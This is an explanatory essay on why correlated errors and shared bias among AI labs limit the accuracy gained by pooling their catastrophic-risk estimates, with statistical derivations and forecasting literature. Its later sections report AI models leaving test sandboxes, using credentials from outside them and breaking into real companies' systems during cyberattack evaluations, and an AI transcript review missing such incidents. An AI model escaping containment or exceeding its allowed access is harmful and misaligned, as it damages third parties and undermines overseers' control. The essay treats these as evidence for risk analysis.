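# How Correlated Errors and Shared Bias Limit the Accuracy Gained by Pooling AI Labs' Risk Estimates

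## What is pooling the labs' risk estimates meant to fix?

Pooling risk estimates means combining several separate judgments of the same danger into one figure. Forecasters in many fields do this because different people's mistakes partly offset each other in an average. In AI, the proposal is for several labs, the companies that build the most capable models, to estimate the risk before one of them takes a step that might prove catastrophic and irreversible, such as training or releasing a very powerful model. Each lab would give a probability or a verbal rating of how likely the step is to lead to a catastrophe. A fixed rule, such as a mean, a median or a vote, would then combine these estimates into a single answer.

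The case for pooling starts with each lab's freedom to go ahead without asking its rivals. If the result were a catastrophe, it would hardly matter to everyone else which lab had caused it, so the risk to the world depends on whether any lab proceeds. The lab with the lowest estimate of the danger is the most likely to proceed, and its estimate may be low because it knows something the others don't or because it has made a mistake.

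### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, which it calls the unilateralist's curse. In one of its illustrations, each of twenty nations could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and starts the emissions. A group like this acts too often, even if nobody is selfish, because one member can act on an overly favourable judgment and the others cannot stop it.

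Their model is short. N agents each consider an initiative whose true value to everyone is V\*, and each wants to act only if V\* is above zero. No agent sees V\* itself. Each sees V\* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. Write F(x) for the probability that an error comes out below x. If V\* is negative, an agent goes wrong when its error exceeds −V\*, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V\*). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V\*)^N, so the probability that at least one acts is

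P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues consider five agents whose errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They put the chance that at least one acts at about 50% when the true value is near −1, though the exact formula gives 58% at −1 and 50% at about −1.13. At −1, a single agent would act mistakenly only 16% of the time. With two agents, the chance that at least one does so is 29%, and with four it is about half.

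Every agent in this model is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many cases. But the highest estimate determines whether the initiative happens, and among five such estimates the highest is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the truth. The gap widens as more agents join. This is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item ends up buying it. Among labs, the lowest risk estimate corresponds to the highest bid.

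Real labs are less impartial than the agents in this model because they earn money and standing from a release, an incentive the model deliberately leaves out. A note in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, treats optimism bias as separate from the curse. The bias makes a mistaken step more likely even for an agent acting alone. The distinction matters because pooling directly addresses the curse but may do nothing about optimism bias.

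How often the unilateralist's curse does harm in practice is debatable. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the reasoning but points out that societies already have many safeguards against it. A chemist who forwards a doubtful drug candidate does little harm, for example, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention in areas without such safeguards, namely tail risks (small probabilities of extreme harm), badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he says future AI is all three. He adds that tail risks leave little data, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse worse. Armstrong doesn't measure the effect, but his argument gives a reason to expect it to be strong among AI labs if their judgments do vary widely.

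### What changes when the labs act on a pooled estimate

In the example with five agents and a true value of −1, the chance of a mistaken step drops from 58% to 16% if only the tallest agent may decide, a deliberately silly rule from Bostrom and colleagues. This is because the decision now depends on one estimate instead of the most favourable of five. If the agents instead average their estimates and act only if the average is above zero, independent errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the average falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the chance of a mistaken step falls to roughly 1.3%.

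Any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic agent achieves most of the improvement from 58% to 16%. The further fall to 1.3% depends on the agents' errors being independent. If all five agents always made the same error, the most optimistic estimate and the average would both be wrong 16% of the time. There would be no outlier and therefore no curse, and averaging would add nothing.

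Bostrom and colleagues observe in another of the 2013 notes that, under the model's assumptions, the plain average is also the best the group can do with its information. They acknowledge in the same set of notes that real agents are likely to have different starting beliefs and information that is not independent. Allowing for this would take a far more complex model.

Besides averaging, each agent could privately require a higher estimate before acting, to allow for the chance that it is the outlier. In a case where the true value varies around zero with standard deviation 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the threshold should be 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. This approach needs no communication, but every agent must know how many others there are and how their errors are distributed, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the calculation in real cases. They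 also consider a majority vote, which they expect to reduce bias only if the individual biases are at least partly independent.

Pooling risk estimates is narrower than any of these schemes, because V\* in the model is the whole value of the initiative, including its benefits. Two labs could accept the same pooled risk of 5% and still disagree about whether it is worth taking. And a pooled estimate lifts the curse only if the labs act on it. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a lab may keep believing its own estimate as long as it does not act on that estimate alone.

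### What the labs publish today

Pooling needs estimates that can be combined, and the labs' published ratings do not come in such a form. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issues a system card (a long report on a model's tests and safeguards) with each release. It also issues a risk report every three to six months, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its overall ratings of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acting against its developers' intentions contributes to a catastrophe, are given in words, not numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". By 1 September 2026, the rating had become "low rather than very low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.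 The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the "low" rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 received the same rating in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

It is hard to know how far "very low" is from "low". In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low", to match a later section of the same document. Neighbouring adjectives are easy to confuse, and a reader cannot work out how much the stated risk changed with the correction. The more detailed argument in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the same problem, because its headings grade claims as "unlikely",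 "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely".

METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much fuller access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk was low, but they find it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

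Labs do publish figures on how their models behave in tests. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the sealed test environment, in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Someone still has to decide whether such figures justify a risk rating like "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi calls that step "a function of vibes", but grants that it leads to good decisions most of the time.

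OpenAI also publishes safety reports with each major launch. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of the reports until he resigned, describing the practice. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, assigns capability levels such as High and Critical in fields like cybersecurity and biology. These levels describe what a model could help someone do, but the probability of a catastrophe also depends on the safeguards, who has access and what those people want. Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "High" therefore can't be averaged.

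There is currently no pool of comparable numerical estimates from the labs, so the case for or against pooling has to rest on theory and on evidence from fields where people make numerical forecasts.

### Log-odds, and the parts of an error

The theory needs a scale on which errors add up sensibly, and probability is a poor one for small risks. If the true risk is 5%, a lab that answers 1% and a lab that answers 9% are both off by four percentage points, but the first has understated the odds about fivefold and the second has not quite doubled them.

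The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of ln(1/19) = −2.94. Even odds have log-odds of 0, and rarer events have more negative log-odds. Multiplying the odds by five adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the log-odds, and dividing by five subtracts 1.61, so overestimating and underestimating the odds by the same factor produce errors of the same size.

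On this scale one can write each lab's estimate as a sum:

estimate = truth + shared bias + correlated noise + idiosyncratic noise.

Idiosyncratic noise is error in one lab's estimate that is unrelated to the other labs' errors. For example, a bug in one lab's test software might cause that lab alone to miss a dangerous behaviour. Correlated noise affects several labs together but has no predictable direction. If every lab relies on the same outside benchmark and it turns out to be unrepresentative, all the estimates shift together, but nobody could have predicted whether they would shift up or down. Shared bias is error with the same expected direction in every lab's estimate. If each lab gains from a release and reads doubtful evidence a little generously, all the estimates will predictably lean low. Shared optimism is a shared bias toward understating the risk.

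The usual measure of overall accuracy is mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth. It equals the squared bias plus the variance, where the variance covers both kinds of noise. A lab whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and no bias has a mean squared error of 1. If the lab also understates the odds fivefold on average, a bias of 1.61 in log-odds, its mean squared error rises to 1.61² + 1, or about 3.59, mostly from bias.

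### Five labs and a 5% risk

All the calculations use one example, in which five labs estimate a true risk of 5%. Their errors in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, so an unbiased lab's estimate falls between about 2% and 12% roughly two times in three. The error correlation, ρ, measures how closely two labs' errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Here it is 0.6 for every pair, which splits each lab's error variance of 1 into 0.6 of correlated noise and 0.4 of idiosyncratic noise. Where the example includes a shared bias, every lab understates the odds fivefold, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 1 to 95 and a typical estimate of 5% into about 1%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI labs.

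In this example, the labs have no shared bias on the question, but their correlated noise happens to be −0.8. The idiosyncratic noise is chosen to cancel exactly, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Lab | Idiosyncratic noise | Estimate in log-odds | Estimate as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −3.14 | 4.1% |
| B | −0.3 | −4.04 | 1.7% |
| C | +0.1 | −3.64 | 2.5% |
| D | −0.9 | −4.64 | 1.0% |
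| E | +0.5 | −3.24 | 3.8% |

Averaging the log-odds gives −3.74, a pooled risk of 2.3%. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each lab is willing to proceed at any risk below 1%. Lab D's unrounded estimate is 0.95%, so it would proceed if the labs acted separately, but no lab would proceed on the pooled estimate. Pooling keeps Lab D from acting on its unusually low estimate. It doesn't recover the true risk of 5%, because all five estimates share an error of −0.8 in log-odds, which averaging can't remove.

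A reader can't tell from the table alone whether the −0.8 came from correlated noise or shared bias, because a shared bias of −0.8 with no correlated noise would have produced the same five answers. The two can be told apart over many questions. Correlated noise with a variance of 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.77, so its average over twenty-five unrelated questions would usually lie within about 0.15 of zero, while a fivefold shared bias would still average −1.61. An observer who knows the direction and rough size of a bias in advance can correct for it, but she can only respond to correlated noise by being less confident in the result.

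For ordinary forecasts, a track record can show which forecasters are more accurate. Building one for catastrophes is close to impossible, because the labs would learn only whether each step ended in disaster, not how risky it had been. At a true risk of 5% a step, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty-five steps is 72%.

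## How much does averaging help when the labs' errors are correlated?

Averaging shrinks only the part of the labs' errors that differs from one lab to the next. The gain in accuracy depends on the number of labs and how correlated their errors are. Once a handful of labs are included, the correlation matters far more than the number of labs.

### The variance of an average

Suppose n labs make unbiased estimates of the same risk in log-odds. Each lab's error has standard deviation σ, and any two labs' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average is the sum of the labs' errors divided by n, so we first need the variance of that sum.

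The variance of a sum equals the separate variances added together, plus twice the covariance of every pair. The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, here ρσ². The n labs contribute n variances of σ² each. They also form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which after doubling contribute n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

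The term ρσ² is the correlated noise, which stays the same however many labs are pooled. The term (1 − ρ)σ²/n is the idiosyncratic noise, which falls towards zero as the number of labs, n, grows. A shared bias would add to the error from both terms, and averaging would not reduce it.

In the running example σ is 1, ρ is 0.6 and n is 5. The variance of the average is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so its standard deviation is 0.82, compared with 0.45 if the labs' errors were unrelated. Roughly two times in three, the average of the five correlated labs falls between 2.3% and 10.7%, which is a little narrower than a single lab's range of 2% to 12%. With unrelated errors, the range for the average would be 3.3% to 7.6%.

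### The effective number of labs

The same result is easier to grasp as a head count. An average of m labs with unrelated errors has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of labs:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), cannot exceed 1/ρ. That inequality rearranges to nρ ≤ 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which simplifies to ρ ≤ 1, and no correlation is larger than 1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

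With ρ at 0.6, five labs count as 1.47 independent labs, ten as 1.56 and infinitely many as 1.67. The table gives the effective number for other correlations, and its last column shows the standard deviation of a five-lab average when each lab's estimate has a standard deviation of 1.

| Error correlation ρ | Two labs | Five labs | Ten labs | Infinitely many | Standard deviation, five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
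| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Averaging estimates from two labs whose errors correlate at 0.3 reduces random error slightly more than averaging estimates from five labs whose errors correlate at 0.6. Averaging five labs at 0.3 reduces it more than averaging any number of labs at 0.6.

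Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent information sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They focused mainly on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, and they described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". A follow-up, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), examines how much an additional correlated expert adds.

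They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. Under the variance formula, averaging n labs instead of using one lowers the variance by (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n)σ², which approaches (1 − ρ)σ² as n grows. Whatever the correlation, two labs therefore achieve half of the possible reduction, three achieve two thirds, and five achieve four fifths. A sixth lab would add very little in the running example.

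Forecasters reached similar conclusions by trial. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 publications, reports a 1978 study by Libby and Blashfield in which the first two or three forecasts brought most of the improvement. Also in 1978, Hogarth recommended consulting 6 to 20 forecasters, and more if they differed more. These findings are compatible because additional forecasters help more when their errors have less in common. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found diminishing returns from averaging more people's judgments and from averaging more judgments made by one person using different methods. Adding people generally helped much more. This would be expected if a person repeats some of the same errors across methods, though the effect of methods could be different for labs running technical tests.

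### What the correlation does to decisions

Clemen and Winkler distinguish the precision of information from its value, meaning how much it improves a decision. They found that when sources are dependent, even an unlimited number of them can be considerably less valuable than perfect information, which means learning the truth before deciding.

Bostrom and colleagues consider five agents facing an initiative with a true value of −1. The table compares the chance of a mistaken step when the agents' errors are uncorrelated with the chance when their correlation, ρ, is 0.6.

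| Who decides | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five may act alone | 58% | 38% |
| One agent, chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| The average of the five | 1.3% | 11% |
| The average of infinitely many | 0% | 10% |

Correlated errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also remove most of the advantage of averaging over a single judgment. At ρ = 0.6, moving from free action to a decision by one agent cuts risk by 22 percentage points, and averaging cuts it by only another 5. Most of the benefit of a joint decision would then come from stopping the most optimistic lab from acting alone.

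### Overconfidence from ignoring the correlation

A group that overlooks the correlation will also misjudge how much to trust its average. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, modeled how to merge experts' probability distributions while allowing for dependence between them. The merged distribution was "quite sensitive" to the degree of dependence.

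The five estimates in the running example average out at a risk of 2.3% whatever correlation we assume, but the uncertainty around that figure depends heavily on the correlation. Suppose an observer has no other information about the risk and knows that the labs have no shared bias. If she assumes the errors are uncorrelated, her 95% interval for the true risk runs from 1.0% to 5.4%, and she gives a risk above 10% a probability of about 0.03%. If she uses the correct correlation of 0.6, the interval runs from 0.5% to 10.6%, and the probability of a risk above 10% is about 3%. This roughly hundredfold difference would matter a good deal to anyone deciding about an irreversible step.

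The spread of the labs' answers is also a poor guide to the accuracy of their average. Statisticians often estimate the standard error of an average by dividing the sample variance by n, the number of answers, and taking the square root. For the five labs this gives 0.28, about a third of the true figure of 0.82. The estimate is too low because the spread reflects only the noise specific to each lab, while correlated noise moves all the answers together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

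So as the correlation between the labs' errors rises, their estimates agree more closely and their average looks more precise. At ρ = 0.9, the same calculation would typically give a standard error of about 0.14, when the real one is 0.96. If five labs all publish figures close to 1%, they may have found strong evidence or made nearly the same error, and readers can't tell which from the agreement alone.

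### Labs that are not equally accurate

Equal weights are best when all the labs are equally accurate and every pair's errors are equally correlated, but not when one lab is clearly more accurate than another.

If two unbiased labs have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.6, a plain average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + 4 + 2 × 0.6 × 1 × 2)/4 = 1.85, compared with 1 for the better lab alone. At this correlation, the average is less accurate than the better lab whenever the worse lab's standard deviation is more than about 1.23 times as large. If the errors were uncorrelated, the ratio would have to exceed 1.73.

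A weighted average can do better. Give the worse lab weight w and the better lab 1 − w. The variance of the result is

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂,

and setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes it smallest:

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, trace this formula to Bates and Granger (1969). The denominator is positive unless the labs are equally accurate and their errors are perfectly correlated, so w has the same sign as the numerator, which is negative when ρ is greater than σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Here the ratio is 0.5 and ρ is 0.6, so w = (1 − 1.2)/(1 + 4 − 2.4) = −0.08. The better lab receives a weight of 1.08.

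A negative weight means that a high estimate from the worse lab lowers the pooled one. This makes sense because the worse lab tends to make the better lab's errors in exaggerated form. With these figures, if the better lab is too low by 1 in log-odds, the worse lab is too low by 1.2 on average. Suppose the better lab answers 4% and the worse lab answers 1%. The worse lab's lower figure is slight evidence that both are too low, so the best combination moves away from it, to 4.4%, above both answers. Radchenko and colleagues make the same point about forecasts in general, that a combination outside the range of the individual forecasts helps when all of them err on the same side.

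In this case the refinement barely reduces the variance, from 1 for the better lab alone to 0.98 with the best weights. In theory, higher correlations allow a much larger reduction. At ρ = 0.9, the formula gives the worse lab a weight of −0.57 and the combined estimate a variance of 0.54, as if the worse lab's estimate precisely measured the better lab's error.

### Why such weights are fragile

That result holds only if ρ is 0.9, and the labs would have to guess ρ. The next table shows what happens when the true correlation is 0.6 but the labs choose weights using a different value. The pooled risk again combines estimates of 4% from the better lab and 1% from the worse one.

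| Guessed ρ | Weight on the worse lab | Pooled risk | Variance the labs expect | Variance they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 3.0% | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 3.5% | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 4.4% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 8.6% | 0.54 | 1.62 |

The same two answers give a pooled risk anywhere from 3.0% to 8.6%, depending only on the guessed correlation. A guess of 0.9 gives the greatest confidence and the worst accuracy. Leaving out the worse lab gives a variance of 1 whatever the correlation is, which is close to the best possible here. Radchenko and colleagues show that the formula is least stable when ρ is near 1 and the two standard deviations are nearly equal, where small changes in either produce large changes in the weights.

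In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of growth in US gross national product from four large econometric models whose errors were very highly correlated. They estimated the best weights from the models' past errors. In one extreme case, they had data from only five earlier quarters, and the weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The individual forecasts lay between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%.

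Longer histories helped, but even with twenty quarters of past errors, the correlation-based weights were less accurate than a simple average on seven of the eight combinations of variable and forecast horizon. The simple average's mean squared error was 17.6% lower on average. Choosing the weights as if the four models were independent, which they plainly weren't, did almost exactly as well as the simple average because it kept the weights positive and close to equal.

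*Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* (1986) also recommends a simple average, based on simulated data and real forecasts of national product. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, identify unstable weight estimates as an important reason why more elaborate averages tend to perform poorly. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, offer a theoretical explanation. The usual proofs that optimal weights are best treat the weights as fixed, but in practice forecasters estimate them, and the estimation errors carry over into the combined forecast.

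Radchenko and colleagues, however, argue that the common practice of setting every negative weight to zero is too strict. They let weights fall below zero, down to a limit chosen for its forecasting performance, and applied this to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Their method improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment. But economic forecasters learn the true figure every few months, so a statistician can estimate how their errors are correlated. AI labs will not build up a comparable record for catastrophes, so any weights that depend on ρ would rest on a guess.

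The labs therefore have a strong case for using a simple method. An equal average is reasonable if no lab is much more accurate than the others. If there is good reason to think one lab's method is far noisier, dropping it is safer than giving it a negative weight. The forecasting studies support ignoring correlations when choosing weights, but the labs still need to consider ρ because the uncertainty around the average depends heavily on it, as seen earlier with the chance of a risk above 10%.

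### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Two labs' errors can be correlated because the labs looked at the same evidence or because they made the same mistake. The correlation ρ may be the same in both cases, but the labs can do more about shared evidence.

Suppose two labs each run 100 tests on a model, and 80 of the tests are the same. Every test measures the quantity the labs care about with a random error of the same typical size, and a shared test gives both labs the same result. Each lab reports the mean of its 100 results. The correlation between the two means is 80/100 = 0.8, so the two labs are equivalent to 2/1.8 = 1.11 independent labs. The average of their reports is about as accurate as the mean of 111 different tests.

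Between them, however, the labs ran 120 different tests. Pooling the raw results and removing the duplicates would give the accuracy of that many tests. Averaging the two reports is less accurate because it counts each shared test twice and each unshared test once, even though all the tests are equally informative. Someone who treated the two reports as independent would claim the accuracy of 200 tests, but the real standard error would be about a third larger than claimed, which is a bigger problem here than the accuracy lost by not sharing the data.

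Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, worked out the general case. One investigator has n₁ observations and another has n₂, with m in common, and nobody can tell which ones overlap. The best combination of their two means is worth

N = n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ − 2m) / (n₁n₂ − m²)

observations. In his example the investigators have 30 and 40 observations and share 10. They hold 60 distinct observations, but the combination is worth only 54.5. The weights are proportional to the number of observations that each investigator alone has, here 20 and 30, so the means get weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Zeckhauser compares the problem to that of examiners who have to agree on a grade after a doctoral candidate's oral exam. Their impressions overlap, and sorting out which ones they have in common would be difficult as well as embarrassing.

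In Zeckhauser's case, a lab's weight can fall to zero but not below. If one lab's 50 tests all appear among another lab's 100, the first lab adds no information and its weight is zero. A weight turns negative only when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, and overlapping samples alone cannot push it above that ratio. A higher correlation would need another explanation, such as a weaker lab that copies a stronger lab's assumptions and exaggerates their effects.

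Clemen (1987), which has the same title as Zeckhauser's paper, returns to the problem for a decision-maker who believes that her experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information. Zeckhauser's formula requires her to know exactly how much information they share, but she sees only their opinions and has to judge the overlap herself.

Now suppose the labs also share an error because all their tests use one scoring method. The method's error could go either way but is the same in every test, and its variance equals that of the random error in a mean of 100 tests. Each lab's report is then only as accurate as 50 tests without the shared error, and the average of the two reports is as accurate as 53. Pooling the raw data raises that to 55. Even if the labs ran an unlimited number of new tests with the same scoring method, their estimate would be no more accurate than 100 tests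 without the shared error. Exchanging data can remove the double counting but not the scoring error.

The labs' estimates may also differ because each lab knows something the others don't, a situation the model of truth plus error doesn't describe well. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, argue that when people combine subjective probabilities, differences in what the forecasters know often matter more than measurement noise. They model forecasters who draw on partly overlapping sources of information.

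Two labs might both start from a risk of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Each then finds a warning sign that doubles the odds, and each reports 9.5%. If they found the same sign, their average of 9.5% is right. If they found two unrelated signs, the odds should double twice, to 4 to 19, which is a risk of 17.4%, so the average is too low. An outsider who sees only the two figures can't tell which case applies without asking the labs what they found.

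## How correlated are the labs' errors likely to be?

Nobody has measured ρ for the labs' estimates of catastrophic risk, because the true risk of a step stays unknown even after the step is taken. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it concerns causes that could make several labs wrong at once, and the rest comes from forecasters and AI models whose errors can be checked.

### What could make the labs wrong together

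The labs' risk estimates plainly have some causes in common. The labs hire the same contractors and run many of the same public benchmarks. Staff move from one lab to another and take their assumptions with them (Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI). The labs train and safeguard their models in similar ways, so if a technique works less well than its users think, every lab that relies on it will probably be overconfident. They also use AI models to grade other models' outputs, because tests produce far more text than people can read.

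*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the correlation between two judges who base their opinions on cues, or pieces of evidence. In the model, this correlation depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how far the judges differentiate between them, the weights the judges give them, and how reliable the judges are. The correlation between cues turned out to be central, so two judges can agree closely without talking to each other if their evidence tends to point the same way.

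A case much simpler than theirs shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose Lab A averages the results of k tests and Lab B averages k different ones. Every test has an error variance of 1. The errors of any two tests correlate at r, whichever lab runs them, perhaps because test designers across the field make similar assumptions. By the formula for the variance of an average, each lab's error has variance r + (1 − r)/k. The covariance between the two labs' errors is r, so

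ρ = r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With r at 0.3, the results are:

| Tests per lab | Error variance of each lab | Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the two labs' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The labs have no tests in common, yet with twenty tests each their errors correlate at 0.90. Each lab has also become much more accurate, because the extra tests average out nearly all of its error except the part that all the tests share. A high ρ can therefore result from careful work. The limit on the labs' accuracy here is the correlated noise, which is 0.3 in every row.

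People who combine advice tend to overlook correlations in the evidence behind it. Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, varied the correlation between advisers' cues in three studies. Participants' confidence did not respond to the correlation and depended mostly on how predictable the event seemed, how far the advisers agreed and how confident the advisers said they were. Advisers can agree because their evidence is correlated, so their agreement is a poor basis for confidence.

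### One contractor and four labs

In 2026 a single contractor's mistake affected four labs. Irregular, an Israeli startup with roughly 45 employees, tests models for several leading labs before release. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, it typically instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack in an isolated environment and then scores the attempt. In this case the environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations.

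Google was the last of the four labs to confirm its part. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four labs were part of the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July. The other labs' statements fit this account. OpenAI lists Irregular among its external testing partners and blames a misconfigured test environment. Meta also blamed a misconfigured environment, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in a third-party evaluation environment, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies Irregular as the tester.

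According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the problem started in one evaluation scenario, whose engineers had invented a company name for the target that turned out to match a real web domain. Models left the simulated environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, which helps explain why nobody noticed for so long.

An error like this can affect the labs' risk estimates in two ways. Until late July, the labs that depended on Irregular to spot such behaviour were missing the same evidence, so any estimate they made before then would have been wrong for the same reason. After the disclosures, the opposite mistake became possible. Anyone who treated the four announcements over seven weeks as four separate observations of models getting out of control would be double counting. Constantin argues that four labs independently losing control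 would be evidence about the models' capability, while one misconfigured environment is mainly a matter of managing a supplier.

The extent of the double counting would be debatable. The faulty environment was one event, but each lab's model still attacked a real target, and those actions are partly separate evidence. Irregular plays this down, saying that the target was poorly secured and that the incident reveals little about any particular model, but it has an obvious interest in that reading. Anthropic, at least, raised its rating of misalignment risk after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. If the other three labs had done the same, four estimates would have risen together, partly because of one contractor's settings.

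Irregular was not behind every such incident, however. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), by the legal-technology organisation EDRM, notes that the company had no part in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, or in an incident during an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own test environment. EDRM concludes that several testing arrangements failed at different points. The labs' testing errors therefore overlap heavily in one area and have separate causes elsewhere.

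### AI models as graders

Labs may also share errors because they rely on AI models to read test results. Anthropic used an AI-driven search of roughly 141,000 transcripts to find the incidents it disclosed in July. According to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If several labs use AI models for this work and the models miss the same things, the labs will share errors even when they share no tests, staff or contractors.

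Several studies measure how often AI models make the same mistakes, though none of them covers judgments of catastrophic risk. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13% respectively.

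A match rate of 60% is not a correlation of 0.6, because it leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which also affects ρ. On Helm, using models from different companies helps little. Two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. The regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 7 percentage points to the match rate and a shared architecture added 8.

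Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to the labs' situation, in which the models gave ratings instead of choosing answers. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the 1,800 pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, which are subjective. If a person rated a résumé too harshly, every model would appear to err in the same direction.

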